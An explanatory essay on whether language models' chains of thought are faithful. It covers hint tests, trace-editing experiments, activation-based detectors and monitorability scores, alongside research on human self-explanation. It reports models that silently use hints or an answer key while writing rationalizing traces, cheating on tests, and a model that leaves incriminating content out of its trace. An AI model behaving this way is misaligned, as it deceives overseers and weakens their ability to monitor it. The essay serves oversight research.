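# Training language models to articulate their reasoning, and whether the resulting chains of thought are faithful

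## Reasoning traces and what makes one faithful

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a language model writes between receiving a question and giving its answer. It may be two lines long for a simple sum, or run for pages for a hard proof. Readers tend to treat it like the working a student shows in an exam, as an account of how the model reached its answer. Sometimes that account is accurate, but sometimes the model reached its answer in a different way from the one the trace describes.

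A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The software running the model picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Each run is called a forward pass. This loop produces the trace first and then the answer. The trace can affect the answer because it is part of the text the model takes in when it produces the answer.

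Developers train models to write traces mainly because it improves their answers. A transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models, has a fixed number of layers, and information moves only upward through them within a forward pass. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a result from a late layer can get back to the early layers only as written text, which makes the trace a kind of working memory. A single pass also cannot run longer on a harder problem, as Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, but a model that writes can keep adding steps. The essay *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* gives the example of converting hexadecimal 66666 to decimal. The model may not have the result stored in its weights, so it works through the conversion, writes down 419,430, and refers back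 to that line later.

However, an improvement in a model's answers does not show that the content of its trace helped. According to *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026), the gain could come from that content, the extra computation that writing the trace allows, or hidden states that the writing helps to organize.

Developers also use traces for oversight, reading them or having other models read them to catch a model that is cheating on a task or working against its instructions. This has become harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its trace. Davies and Bearman (2026) note in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have reported similar difficulties with their own recent models.

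### The rationale as a latent variable

A rationale is a written explanation paired with a question and an answer, which developers can use as training data. Write x for the question, r for the rationale and y for the answer. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, an early method for training a model on its own explanations, describe the model's chance of answering y as:

p(y|x) = Σ_r p(r|x) p(y|x,r)

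The model first samples a rationale r based on the question, then samples an answer y based on both the question and r. The overall probability of y is the sum, over every rationale the model could write, of the probability that it writes that rationale and then answers y. When the model answers a new question, r is its reasoning trace.

Suppose the model's reasoning on some problem is sound in 70 percent of attempts and muddled in the rest. If it reaches the right answer 95 percent of the time after sound reasoning and 10 percent of the time after muddled reasoning, its accuracy is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10, or 69.5 percent.

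Statisticians call r a latent variable because a typical dataset lists questions and answers but leaves out the steps between them. According to *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023), adding this variable helps when it turns one difficult inference into a chain of easier ones. The gain from writing a trace is the difference between the sum and the probability of y when the same model answers without a trace, two quantities that *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) explicitly distinguishes.

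In the formula, how much a rationale r contributes to the probability of y depends on how likely the model is to write r and how likely it is to answer y afterward. The rationale does not have to be true or even sensible.

### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definitions of plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that produced the model's output. For a reasoning trace, that process consists of the factors and steps behind the answer. An explanation can be convincing without being faithful at all. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that is wrong about how the model reached it. They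 suggest that such an explanation may be the worst possible outcome for that judge.

They also hold that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation. Someone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation against it would not need the explanation, so human ratings measure plausibility instead. Researchers have to use indirect tests, such as editing the trace and seeing whether the answer changes, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating such tests as an open problem.

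Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no method would meet a strict yes-or-no standard. It is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given purpose.

### Two routes from prompt to answer

The last term of the formula, p(y|x,r), conditions the answer on the prompt as well as the rationale. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) draw this as a graph with arrows from the prompt to the trace, from the prompt to the output, and from the trace to the output. Something in the prompt can therefore determine the answer either through the trace or directly.

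A trace is load-bearing if the model needs it to reach the answer, so that altering the trace alters the answer. It is post-hoc if the model had already settled on the answer by other means and the trace only justifies it. Post-hoc traces are common in at least some models. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) presents evidence from the activations of instruction-tuned models (models trained to follow requests) that the answer is often fixed before the trace begins.

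Suppose a prompt asks for 17 × 24 and accidentally includes the answer key, which gives 408. The model writes that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the total is 408. The working is valid and doesn't mention the key, so a reader can't tell from it whether the model got 408 from the arithmetic or from the key.

If the key contains a wrong answer, 418, the model might write that 17 × 4 is 78 and arrive at 418. If it reliably gets 408 without the key, the key almost certainly caused the error, but it could have done so in two ways. The model may have copied 418 and written a trace to match, or the key may have biased the trace, introducing the multiplication error that led to 418. One way to find out is to move the trace to a prompt without the key and sample the answer again, as *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) does with medical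 questions. Any remaining pull toward 418 must then come from the trace.

Real models behave much like this. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) describe models that switch to a hinted option on multiple-choice questions and write a trace that rationalizes the choice without acknowledging the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured how much the hint changed the probability of the hinted answer directly and how much it did so through the trace. They isolated the direct route by holding the trace fixed and adding the hint to the prompt. They isolated the route through the trace by keeping the original prompt and swapping in the trace that the model had written under the hint. Hints that gave the answer in a metadata tag worked mostly by the direct route. A subtler cue, black squares marking the suggested option, worked mostly through the trace,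 although the traces contained no mention of the squares.

Zaman and Srivastava conclude that a trace that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since any summary of a computation spread across a whole network has to be selective. They are right that the omission doesn't prove the trace had no effect on the answer, but it still matters to anyone relying on the trace. Someone reading the faulty multiplication, for example, would find and correct the arithmetic error without learning about the key.

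### Four properties that come apart

People who call a trace "good" may mean that its reasoning is correct, that the answer depends on it, that it discloses what influenced the answer, or that it is useful to a monitor (a person or program checking the model for some behavior). Faithfulness, as defined above, concerns the second and third. If the monitor is checking for use of the key, the answer-key example can be adjusted so that any one of these properties holds while the other three fail.

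| Property | A case in which it holds alone |
|---|---|
| Correct | The model copies 408 from the key and adds valid working that had no effect on the answer; the monitor suspects nothing. |
| Load-bearing | The key, 418, induces an innocent-looking slip in the working, and the answer depends on the slip; the monitor passes it. |
| Discloses the influence | The model writes "the key has 418, so the product is 418" in a script the monitor cannot read; it would have answered 418 with no trace. |
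| Useful to a monitor | The model copies 418 and adds working, with no mention of the key, that lurches to 418 so abruptly that the monitor infers copying. |

Experiments have found less clear-cut versions of these cases. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) studied a hard medical-diagnosis task and selected correct answers that the model had less than a 1 percent chance of giving without a trace. Those traces cannot be post-hoc. Yet the patient's sex influenced at least 19 percent of the answers, and the traces almost never mentioned that influence. A model can use both routes at once. For example, it might need its trace to convert laboratory values into familiar units but take in the patient's age directly from the prompt, in a single forward pass.

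A wrong trace can also be hard to detect. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a jury of three language models some computer code, another model's trace and answer about a possible security flaw, and the reference answer. For one of the models under review, the jury's verdicts were right 42 percent of the time, while always picking the most common verdict would have been right 53 percent of the time. All three jury models accepted one trace that attributed a memory overflow to null characters inside a piece of text. That mechanism is impossible because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character.

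Researchers disagree about whether a monitor needs a faithful trace. Davies and Bearman list faithfulness among five conditions for monitoring; the others are that the trace exists and is necessary for complex reasoning, that people can read it, that the monitor catches harmful behavior, and that the trace adds something to watching the model's actions. Anwar and colleagues prove a weaker requirement, that a trace can help a monitor predict a property of the output only if it carries information about the output beyond what the prompt contains. A post-hoc trace can meet this requirement, for instance by quoting part of the answer to come. But a trace that meets it may still not help, since the information may concern something other than what the monitor is looking for.

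The disagreement shrinks once we specify what the monitor is used to find out. A trace that gives a false reason for the cheating line can be enough to predict whether a program will cheat its tests, but the false reason doesn't help explain why the model gave its answer.

### What a training signal acts on

Developers have three broad ways to train a model to write traces, and each acts on a different part of the formula.

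The first is imitation of written reasoning. The developer collects rationales from people or models and trains the network to assign higher probability to each token of the rationale and then of the answer. This changes both p(r|x) and p(y|x,r), and it rewards resemblance to the examples. Jacovi and Goldberg noted in 2020 that when a system learns to explain itself from human-written explanations, plausibility dominates and nothing guarantees faithfulness. Some training sets even include rationales generated from the correct answer. When a model got a problem wrong, Zelikman and colleagues gave it the correct answer as a hint, asked for a rationale leading to that answer, and then trained on the result with the hint removed.

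An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. The developer lets the model write a trace and an answer, checks the answer, and makes the whole sequence more probable if the answer is right. The content of the trace is not rewarded directly. Korbak and colleagues compare it to the network's internal activations, which training also shapes only through their contribution to a rewarded answer. The model is therefore free to write whatever helps, including things a developer would rather not see. A 408 copied from the key also gets the same reward as a calculated 408, and training makes the unused working beside the copied answer more probable too.

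A trace reward depends on what the trace contains. A grader, usually another model, might reward valid steps or penalize an expressed intention to cheat. This pushes p(r|x) toward content the grader favors, and a grader that sees only the text is in the same position as Jacovi and Goldberg's human rater. According to Korbak and colleagues, such rewards could lead models to reason more safely, but they could also make traces a less accurate guide to how models reach their decisions.

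In their ordinary forms, none of these signals compares the trace with the computation that produced the answer. Any faithfulness that results is a by-product, perhaps because the model cannot solve the problem without writing down the steps it uses. Educators call putting one's reasoning into words articulation, and some ask learners to do it because they believe it improves the reasoning. For language models, the first question is whether training them to articulate their reasoning makes their accounts of it accurate.

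## What explaining does for human learners

### Cognitive apprenticeship

Collins, Brown and Newman (1987) made an influential argument for articulation in *Cognitive Apprenticeship*, a report that became a book chapter in 1989. They started from a West African tailoring shop that the anthropologist Jean Lave had studied, where an apprentice could watch a garment take shape and the master could see and correct the apprentice's mistakes. In school, by contrast, a teacher who receives a wrong answer in algebra can't see which step went wrong or why the student chose it, and a student who sees only the teacher's finished solution can't see the decisions behind it. Cognitive apprenticeship is a set of methods for making this thinking visible to both.

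There are six methods. In modeling, the teacher does a task while saying her thoughts aloud. In coaching, she watches the student work and offers hints. In scaffolding, she does the parts the student can't yet manage, and does less as the student improves. Articulation is any way of getting students to put their knowledge, reasoning or problem-solving into words. In reflection, students compare their own process with that of an expert or another student, and in exploration they find and frame their own problems.

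A teacher can get students to articulate their thinking by asking why one summary of a text is good and another poor, until they have an explicit idea of what a good summary needs. Students can also talk through their thoughts as they write, or critique each other's work. In reciprocal teaching, a method for teaching reading, students take turns playing the teacher, asking a question about each paragraph, summarizing it and predicting what comes next. Collins and colleagues report that it raised comprehension scores, especially among poor readers. But those students also received modeling and coaching, so the result doesn't show how much articulation contributed.

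Collins and colleagues expected articulation to give students conscious access to their own strategies, and so more control over them. They also wanted teachers to see how students think, since teachers can't make fine corrections otherwise. These benefits are separate, because a student might get better at algebra by explaining it even if her explanations misdescribe how she solves equations. Collins and colleagues doubted that anyone could make every strategy behind skilled work explicit.

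### The self-explanation effect

Most of the evidence that explaining improves learning concerns self-explanation, in which learners explain new material to themselves as they study it. In *Self-Explanations* (Chi, Bassok and colleagues, 1989), eight students who had never taken college physics worked through textbook chapters on motion and forces until they could answer questions about them. They then studied three worked examples, saying what they understood after each line. The examples left a lot for them to work out. In one, about a block hanging from three strings, students were told to treat the knot where the strings meet as "the body" but weren't told why. (The knot is at rest, so the forces on it must cancel, which gives the equations for the strings.) The students then attempted 12 problems modeled on the examples and 7 harder ones from the end of the chapter.

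Chi and colleagues split the eight students into the four who solved the most problems, averaging 82 percent, and the four who solved the fewest, averaging 46 percent. The better solvers had justified steps about 15 times per example, for instance by giving a step's purpose or the conditions under which it applies. The weaker solvers had done so about 3 times. Both groups had described Newton's laws equally well before they reached the examples, so a better grasp of the laws doesn't account for the gap. However, eight people is a very small sample, and the better solvers spent almost twice as long on each example. The researchers also didn't assign students to explain more or less, so strong students may just explain more.

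To test this, Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994), in *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, prompted 14 eighth-graders to explain each sentence of a 101-sentence passage on the human circulatory system as they read it. Ten others read the passage twice without prompts. The prompted students' scores rose 32 percentage points between tests given before and after the reading, and the others' rose 22. On the harder questions, which required inferences beyond the text, the gains were 22.6 and 12.5 points.

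The researchers also used what each student said and drew to reconstruct the student's mental model of where blood goes. Half of the students began with a model in which blood makes a single loop from the heart to the body and back. In the correct model, blood makes two loops, one through the lungs and one through the rest of the body, passing through the heart each time. Eight of the 14 prompted students ended with the most accurate model, compared with two of the nine unprompted students who hadn't started with it.

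This is better evidence that explaining causes learning, but the two groups differed in other ways. The second reading was supposed to equalize study time, but the prompted students spent about two hours on the passage while the others spent about one. The experimenter also asked the prompted students what 22 parts of the system were for, which drew their attention to material that would be on the test.

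Bisra and colleagues (2018) statistically combined 69 comparisons from 64 research reports in a meta-analysis. Learners induced to self-explain scored 0.55 standard deviations higher on average than learners in the comparison groups. If scores follow a bell curve, the average self-explainer did better than about 71 percent of the comparison group.

The size of the effect varied with the type of prompt. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), a short review for teachers, lists average effects of 0.87 for prompts to conceptualize the material, 0.68 for prompts to explain it and 0.42 for prompts to justify something. Metacognitive prompts, which ask students about their own understanding, had an average effect of only 0.19 across three comparisons. The British Psychological Society's digest of the meta-analysis describes this as logical, because students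 who describe their own state of knowledge aren't elaborating on the material or connecting its parts. The differences come from comparing separate studies, so something other than the prompt may explain them. Still, people want a reasoning trace to justify an answer or report on the reasoner, and the prompts closest to those requests were among those with the smallest benefits for students.

Explaining takes longer than reading or practicing, so extra study time may account for some of the gains reported across this literature. In some mathematics experiments, the advantage of self-explanation disappeared when researchers gave the comparison group extra problems to fill the same total time. There is also limited evidence that the gains in mathematics last beyond an immediate test or appear in ordinary classrooms. It is reasonable to conclude that explaining often helps people learn, but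 the average effect probably overstates how much more they would gain from an hour of explaining than from an hour of practice.

### How explaining could help

One proposed mechanism is that learners who explain fill gaps in what they have read. The passage on circulation states that the septum divides the heart lengthwise, and that the right side pumps blood to the lungs and the left side to the rest of the body. One student explained that the septum is there "so that the blood doesn't get mixed up", which the passage hadn't mentioned. The text gave the function of only 11 of the 22 parts the experimenter asked about, but the prompted students described the missing functions correctly 73 percent of the time. They inferred these functions by combining sentences from different places in the text, or the text with everyday knowledge.

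Physics students have similar gaps to fill. VanLehn, Jones and Chi found in 1992 that the textbook supplied only 50 to 60 percent of the rules needed for the kind of problems used in the 1989 study. Their program, Cascade, learns from worked examples by trying to derive each line. When its existing rules can't produce the next line, it uses more general knowledge to infer a new rule, which it can apply to later problems. Cascade reproduced the main findings about students who explain a lot and those who explain little.

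Explaining may also lead learners to revise their beliefs. One boy in the 1994 study first thought that blood goes straight from the lungs to the rest of the body. When he read that oxygenated blood returns to the heart, he explained that it "has to go back to the heart" before going anywhere else, and so corrected his model. Chi and colleagues argue that explaining one sentence at a time helps because each conflict with the text is small enough to notice and repair.

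They contrast this with a student from another researcher's work, who had read about blood clots and then gave the textbook account of how a cut heals, in which platelets form a scab that protects the skin. When asked for their own theory, the student said that the cut blood vessel dies and the heart stops sending blood to it until it heals. The textbook explanation hadn't replaced the student's earlier one, and a teacher who heard only the textbook account would have had no reason to suspect that the student still held another theory.

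A self-explanation can be useful even if it is wrong. About a quarter of the explanations in both the physics and the biology study were wrong, and the pattern of results stayed the same when the researchers left those out. Chi and colleagues suggest that mistakes may even help, because a student who has put a wrong idea into words can more easily notice when a later sentence contradicts it, provided the later sentence is right.

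It is less clear that learners have to produce the explanation themselves. Lewandowsky reports in *Generating the angular velocities of planetary and annular gears* that some studies have favored self-generated explanations and others provided ones, with no difference on balance. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the information in an explanation rather than from composing it.

### When explaining gets in the way

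Prompts to explain can also do harm. Rittle-Johnson and Loehr's review, *Eliciting explanations* (2016), found a growing number of studies in which the prompts improved some aspects of learning and reduced others. Drawing on that review, Learning and the Brain's *The Hidden Tradeoffs of Self-Explanation* advises teachers to use self-explanation for broad concepts more than for details, ask targeted questions, and correct misconceptions beforehand, because students usually benefit most from explaining correct information. This fits with the 1994 study, where students sometimes explained the text wrongly without harm, but the text was reliable and gave them repeated chances to recover.

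Explaining can also make learners rely too much on general rules. In *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, Williams and Lombrozo propose that people who explain look for a pattern that covers as many cases as possible, which is useful when such a pattern exists. In *The Hazards of Explanation*, Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder asked participants to learn categories whose patterns had exceptions. In two experiments, one on classifying artifacts and one on classifying people, explaining led participants to overgeneralize and hindered their learning. Similarly, a child who explains each English past tense as "you add -ed" may learn "walked" and "jumped" sooner but take longer to accept "went".

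### Whether people describe their own thinking accurately

A student's account shows a teacher how the student thinks only if it is accurate, and none of the learning studies above tested whether students' accounts were. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence that people are often wrong about why they did something. In one experiment, they asked passersby to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid in a row. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

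Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people may have little or no direct access to the processes that connect a stimulus to their response. According to the passage quoted in *The limits of introspection*, people instead rely on their existing theories about what causes what, and on how plausible a cause seems. Their explanations can still be right. If one pair of stockings had a large hole, people would avoid it and correctly give the hole as the reason. But someone who only watched them choose could give the same reason, so their correct answer isn't evidence that they have special insight into their own minds.

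In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) studied how people explain choices they never made. Participants chose which of two photographed faces they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter secretly handed them the photo they had rejected and asked why they had picked it. Many didn't notice the switch and gave reasons anyway. The researchers found very few differences in wording between these reasons and the reasons people gave for their real choices.

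Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report. A reanalysis of one of the supporting experiments found evidence that participants had some access to what had influenced them.

The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended some kinds of verbal reports, arguing that accuracy depends on what the experimenter asks for and when. People who think aloud during a task say whatever is passing through short-term memory, such as "seven times four is twenty-eight, carry the two". People who explain why they took a step have to find or construct a reason, and may bring in thoughts that had no part in the original process. Ericsson and Simon therefore regarded thinking aloud during a task as a usable record of a sequence of thoughts, but had much less confidence in explanations and in reports given afterward. The passersby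 with the stockings were giving reasons after the fact, so their errors are compatible with this view.

Fox, Ericsson and Best tested part of the theory in a 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. People who thought aloud performed about as well as people who worked in silence, although they tended to take longer. People told to describe or explain their thoughts performed better than the silent group, so asking for an explanation changed the thinking it was supposed to describe.

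The unchanged scores suggest that thinking aloud mostly doesn't change how a person thinks, but they don't show that the reports are complete. People can leave thoughts out, and a process that never enters short-term memory won't appear in the report. Some experiments have found that thinking aloud makes people worse at recognizing faces and at solving problems that require a sudden insight, both of which involve processes that are hard to put into words.

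Chi and colleagues made the same distinction in their 1994 paper, writing that thinking aloud displays problem solving, whereas self-explaining adds inferences and builds a mental structure. Self-explaining, the kind of talk with the best evidence for learning, is therefore a poor record of how the person would have thought without it. Self-explanations also tend to be about the subject matter rather than the speaker's thinking. A student who explains what the septum is for is making a claim about hearts, and the claim can be true and useful without revealing how she arrived at it.

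Learning gains therefore don't show that people report their thinking accurately. Likewise, better answers after training on explanations don't show that a language model's traces are faithful.

### What a training method would have to reproduce

The human evidence offers some support for training on explanations written with the answer already known. The physics students were explaining solutions given in their textbook, and those who explained more did better on new problems. A model is in a roughly similar position when a developer shows it the correct answer and asks for a rationale, as Zelikman and colleagues did. But an explanation of a given solution can at most show why the solution is right. The students hadn't found the textbook's solutions themselves, so their explanations couldn't report how they had found them.

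For the analogy with students to extend further, a training method would have to reproduce how they revise their beliefs while explaining. The boy who thought blood went straight from the lungs to the body changed his mind partway through the passage and could use the corrected account from then on. A language model can correct itself within a trace, but its weights normally stay fixed while it writes, so a lasting change has to come from a training update. If developers train a model on its own explanations that ended in correct answers, the update may strengthen a flawed explanation that happened to reach the right result. If they train it to imitate another model's reasoning, it could end up like the student with two theories of how a cut heals, able to give the new account while still getting its answers in the old way.

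A training method would also need something like a teacher who probes the explanation. When students in the 1994 study gave vague explanations, the experimenter asked them what they meant. A teacher can go further and check an explanation against what the student does next. If a student says she compares fractions by finding a common denominator, but the teacher suspects she just picks the one with the larger numerator, the teacher can ask her to compare 2/3 and 3/8, because the two methods give different answers. A grader that only scores a finished trace doesn't do this. It would have to use the explanation to predict the model's answer to a changed problem, give the model that problem, and base the reward on whether the prediction held.

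## How the faithfulness of a trace is tested

Researchers test whether a trace is faithful by adding something to the prompt or editing the trace, then comparing what the model does with what a reader of the trace would expect. They also examine the network's internals or measure how well a monitor can predict the model's behavior from the trace.

### Hints in the prompt

In a hint test, the researcher asks the model the same question with and without a cue that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the cued answer, the cue probably caused the switch, and the researcher checks whether the trace mentions the cue.

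Turpin and colleagues established this method in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, describe one version, in which every multiple-choice example in the prompt had its correct option in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position on new questions, even when it was wrong. They wrote detailed arguments for their choice and never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent.

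In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran hint tests on 12 open-weight reasoning models. For each of 498 multiple-choice questions, every hint pointed to the same wrong answer. Five of the hints were written as text, and the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times in response to them. Young used two methods to decide whether a trace acknowledged the hint. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace relied on the hint to reach its answer. In the other, a keyword search counted any mention of the hint, and three other models judged the traces in which the search found nothing.

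| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, Claude judge | Acknowledged, keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data tags list this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without authorization | 79.4% | 88.4% |

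The overall rate, as measured by the Claude judge, was 69.7 percent. It ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was only weakly related to model size.

These rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgment. Almost every trace written under the professor hint passed the keyword method, but the Claude judge classified only about half as relying on the professor's opinion. The ranking of models also changes, with Qwen3.5-27B first by the keyword method and seventh by the Claude judge. For DeepSeek-R1, Young reported a rate of 74.8 percent, while Chen and colleagues reported 39 percent in 2025 with less explicit hints and a different judge. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a replication on 30 models, reports that an old Claude model found far fewer acknowledgments than a new one in the same DeepSeek-R1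 transcripts. Nobody has ground-truth labels to settle which judge is right.

The replication also found that all 30 models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones. Part of this gap was an artifact, because a model that first gets a question wrong may solve it on the second attempt without using the hint, and then it has no influence to report. When researchers removed the questions that a model sometimes solved without help, the median gap fell from 34 percentage points to 19. For many of the newest models, researchers can see only a summary of the trace, so the test measures what the summary contains.

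A hint test also has to exclude trials in which the model ignored the hint, since it then had nothing to disclose. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, found that 11 models mentioned hints in only 20.7 percent of trials, but this figure includes such trials. When Mehta told models to report any hints they noticed, they did so every time. They also reported hints in 68.2 percent of trials that contained none, so a mention is weak evidence that a hint affected the answer.

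A trace that fails a hint test may still have contributed to the answer. Barez and colleagues note that a model that acknowledges every hint could still omit other causes of its answer or write steps that have no effect on it.

### Edits to the trace

Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on the trace by changing the trace. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

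"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" first cuts each trace short after each sentence in turn and asks the model for its answer. If the model gives the same answer from half a trace as from the whole, the second half probably made no difference. Having the trace changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of school science questions.

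The researchers also inserted mistakes into traces. In one problem, 30 percent of a population owns a television and 24 percent of those owners have at least four, so 7.2 percent of the population has at least four. They changed the 24 to 20 partway through the trace and let the model continue. It calculated 6 percent, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67 percent instead of the correct 7.2. The model was clearly using the altered trace.

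A model's answers can depend on its trace even when the trace barely improves accuracy. On a set of logic questions, writing a trace raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, but the answers depended on the trace more than those on any other set except algebra. Dependence also varied with the model. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a trace more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did, perhaps because the larger model could answer more questions without one.

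Two further edits tested whether a trace helps in ways a reader can't see. Replacing the trace with a string of dots gave the model extra computation but no written steps, and accuracy didn't improve. Rewording the trace left accuracy about the same, so the benefit probably didn't come from information hidden in its exact wording. Lanham and colleagues stress that each test can rule out only one way of being unfaithful, and that they had no independent record of the model's reasoning to check the trace against.

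Editing a trace can make a step seem more or less important than it was. Barez and colleagues point out that an edited trace may be unlike anything the model would write, so the answer may change because the text is strange rather than because the deleted step mattered. A network can also have several ways to reach the same result. If a researcher deletes "144 = 12 × 12" and the model still gives 12 as the square root of 144, the model may never have used that line, or it may have switched to another method when the line was removed.

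Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, extended this kind of experiment by asking the model about the edit's effect. They used 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, where one item nearly always appears in the answer. They inserted a sentence into the trace telling the model to leave that item out. Some insertions gave a mild reason, for example that propagandists had exploited Einstein's name. Others gave an extreme one, that Einstein was human and the model hated humans.

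| Model | Lists with the expected item, no insertion | After mild reason | After extreme reason | Disclosed mild reason | Disclosed extreme reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 43.6% | 26.4% | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 7.1% | 8.1% | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 13.9% | 7.8% | 14.2% | 1.0% |

The inserted text clearly affected the lists, but when the researchers asked why the item was missing, the models usually gave another reason, such as wanting a diversity of fields. This resembles the experiment in which people explained why they had chosen a photograph they had actually rejected. The result shows that a model's later explanation can be unfaithful even when its trace explicitly contains the real cause. It is weaker evidence about the traces models write on their own, because the researchers wrote the decisive sentence.

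### Comparisons with the computation inside the network

In hint tests and edits, researchers infer the model's computation from its behavior. Researchers with access to the network can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer. Barez and colleagues recount a case from Lindsey and colleagues in which the prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that gave a cosine as 0.8 and used it to reach 4. The researchers traced how internal features affected one another and found that the model had started from the 4 and worked backward to the 0.8.

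Tracing of this kind is laborious. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) present an automatic detector called VERITAS. It records the model's internal state at the ends of sentences and clauses, at many layers of the network. A mathematical tool called the Jacobian lens translates each state into the words it makes the model more likely to write. The researchers compare pairs of traces on the same question, one labeled faithful and the other unfaithful, to find words that distinguish the two at each layer and stage of the trace. VERITAS measures how strongly a new trace's internal states match these words and how the match changes over the course of the trace. A simple statistical classifier uses these measurements to label the trace faithful or unfaithful.

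The words that distinguished faithful traces were mostly about the problem itself and, later on, about checking the work, while those that distinguished unfaithful traces were mostly about explaining and reporting.

Wang and colleagues scored the VERITAS detector by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful traces. Guessing would score 0.5. Across five datasets, VERITAS averaged 0.749 on a Qwen model and 0.737 on a Llama model. On the Qwen model, a truncation test averaged about 0.61 and a language model reading the trace about 0.58. Internal states therefore contain evidence that the text lacks, but VERITAS still gets roughly a quarter of cases wrong. It also learns from labels assigned by other means, so mistakes in those labels can carry over. And a pattern that separates the two groups of traces may not have caused the answers. Barez and colleagues describe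 this as a general difficulty, since methods that give detailed causal evidence tend to scale poorly, while those that need less compute are coarse or only show correlations.

### Monitorability scores

Monitorability is how well an observer can predict properties of a model's behavior from what the observer is shown. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which presents the company's paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, describes 13 evaluations of three types:

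- Intervention evaluations change something in the model's situation, for example by adding a hint, and test whether a monitor can tell from the trace that the change affected the model's behavior.
- Process evaluations use tasks with few possible solutions, such as a math problem that requires one of a few theorems. Experts list the possible routes, and the monitor has to say which one the model took.
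- Outcome-property evaluations use a property that researchers can measure in the output, such as whether a program cheats its tests. The monitor has to predict it.

A trace can leave things out and still do well on these tests. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that leaves "2 × 2 = 4" out of its trace while doing long multiplication. Any monitor that knows this fact can still follow the trace.

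*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines the score as the product of the monitor's true positive rate and its true negative rate. Suppose a monitor reads 100 traces from runs in which the model cheated and 100 from runs in which it didn't. If it flags 80 of the first group and clears 90 of the second group, its true positive rate is 0.8, its true negative rate is 0.9, and the score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

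Because the two rates are multiplied, a monitor must do well on both to score well. A monitor that flags everything catches every cheat but clears none of the runs without cheating, so it scores 1 × 0 = 0, where an average would give it 0.5. One that flags at random half the time scores 0.25. Accuracy would also be misleading. If only one run in 100 involves cheating, a monitor that never flags anything is right 99 percent of the time, but its score is 0. In one setting of *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026), stating a nudge openly instead of implying it raised the detection rate by 11 percentage points, but false alarms also rose, so the score only went from 0.486 to 0.496.

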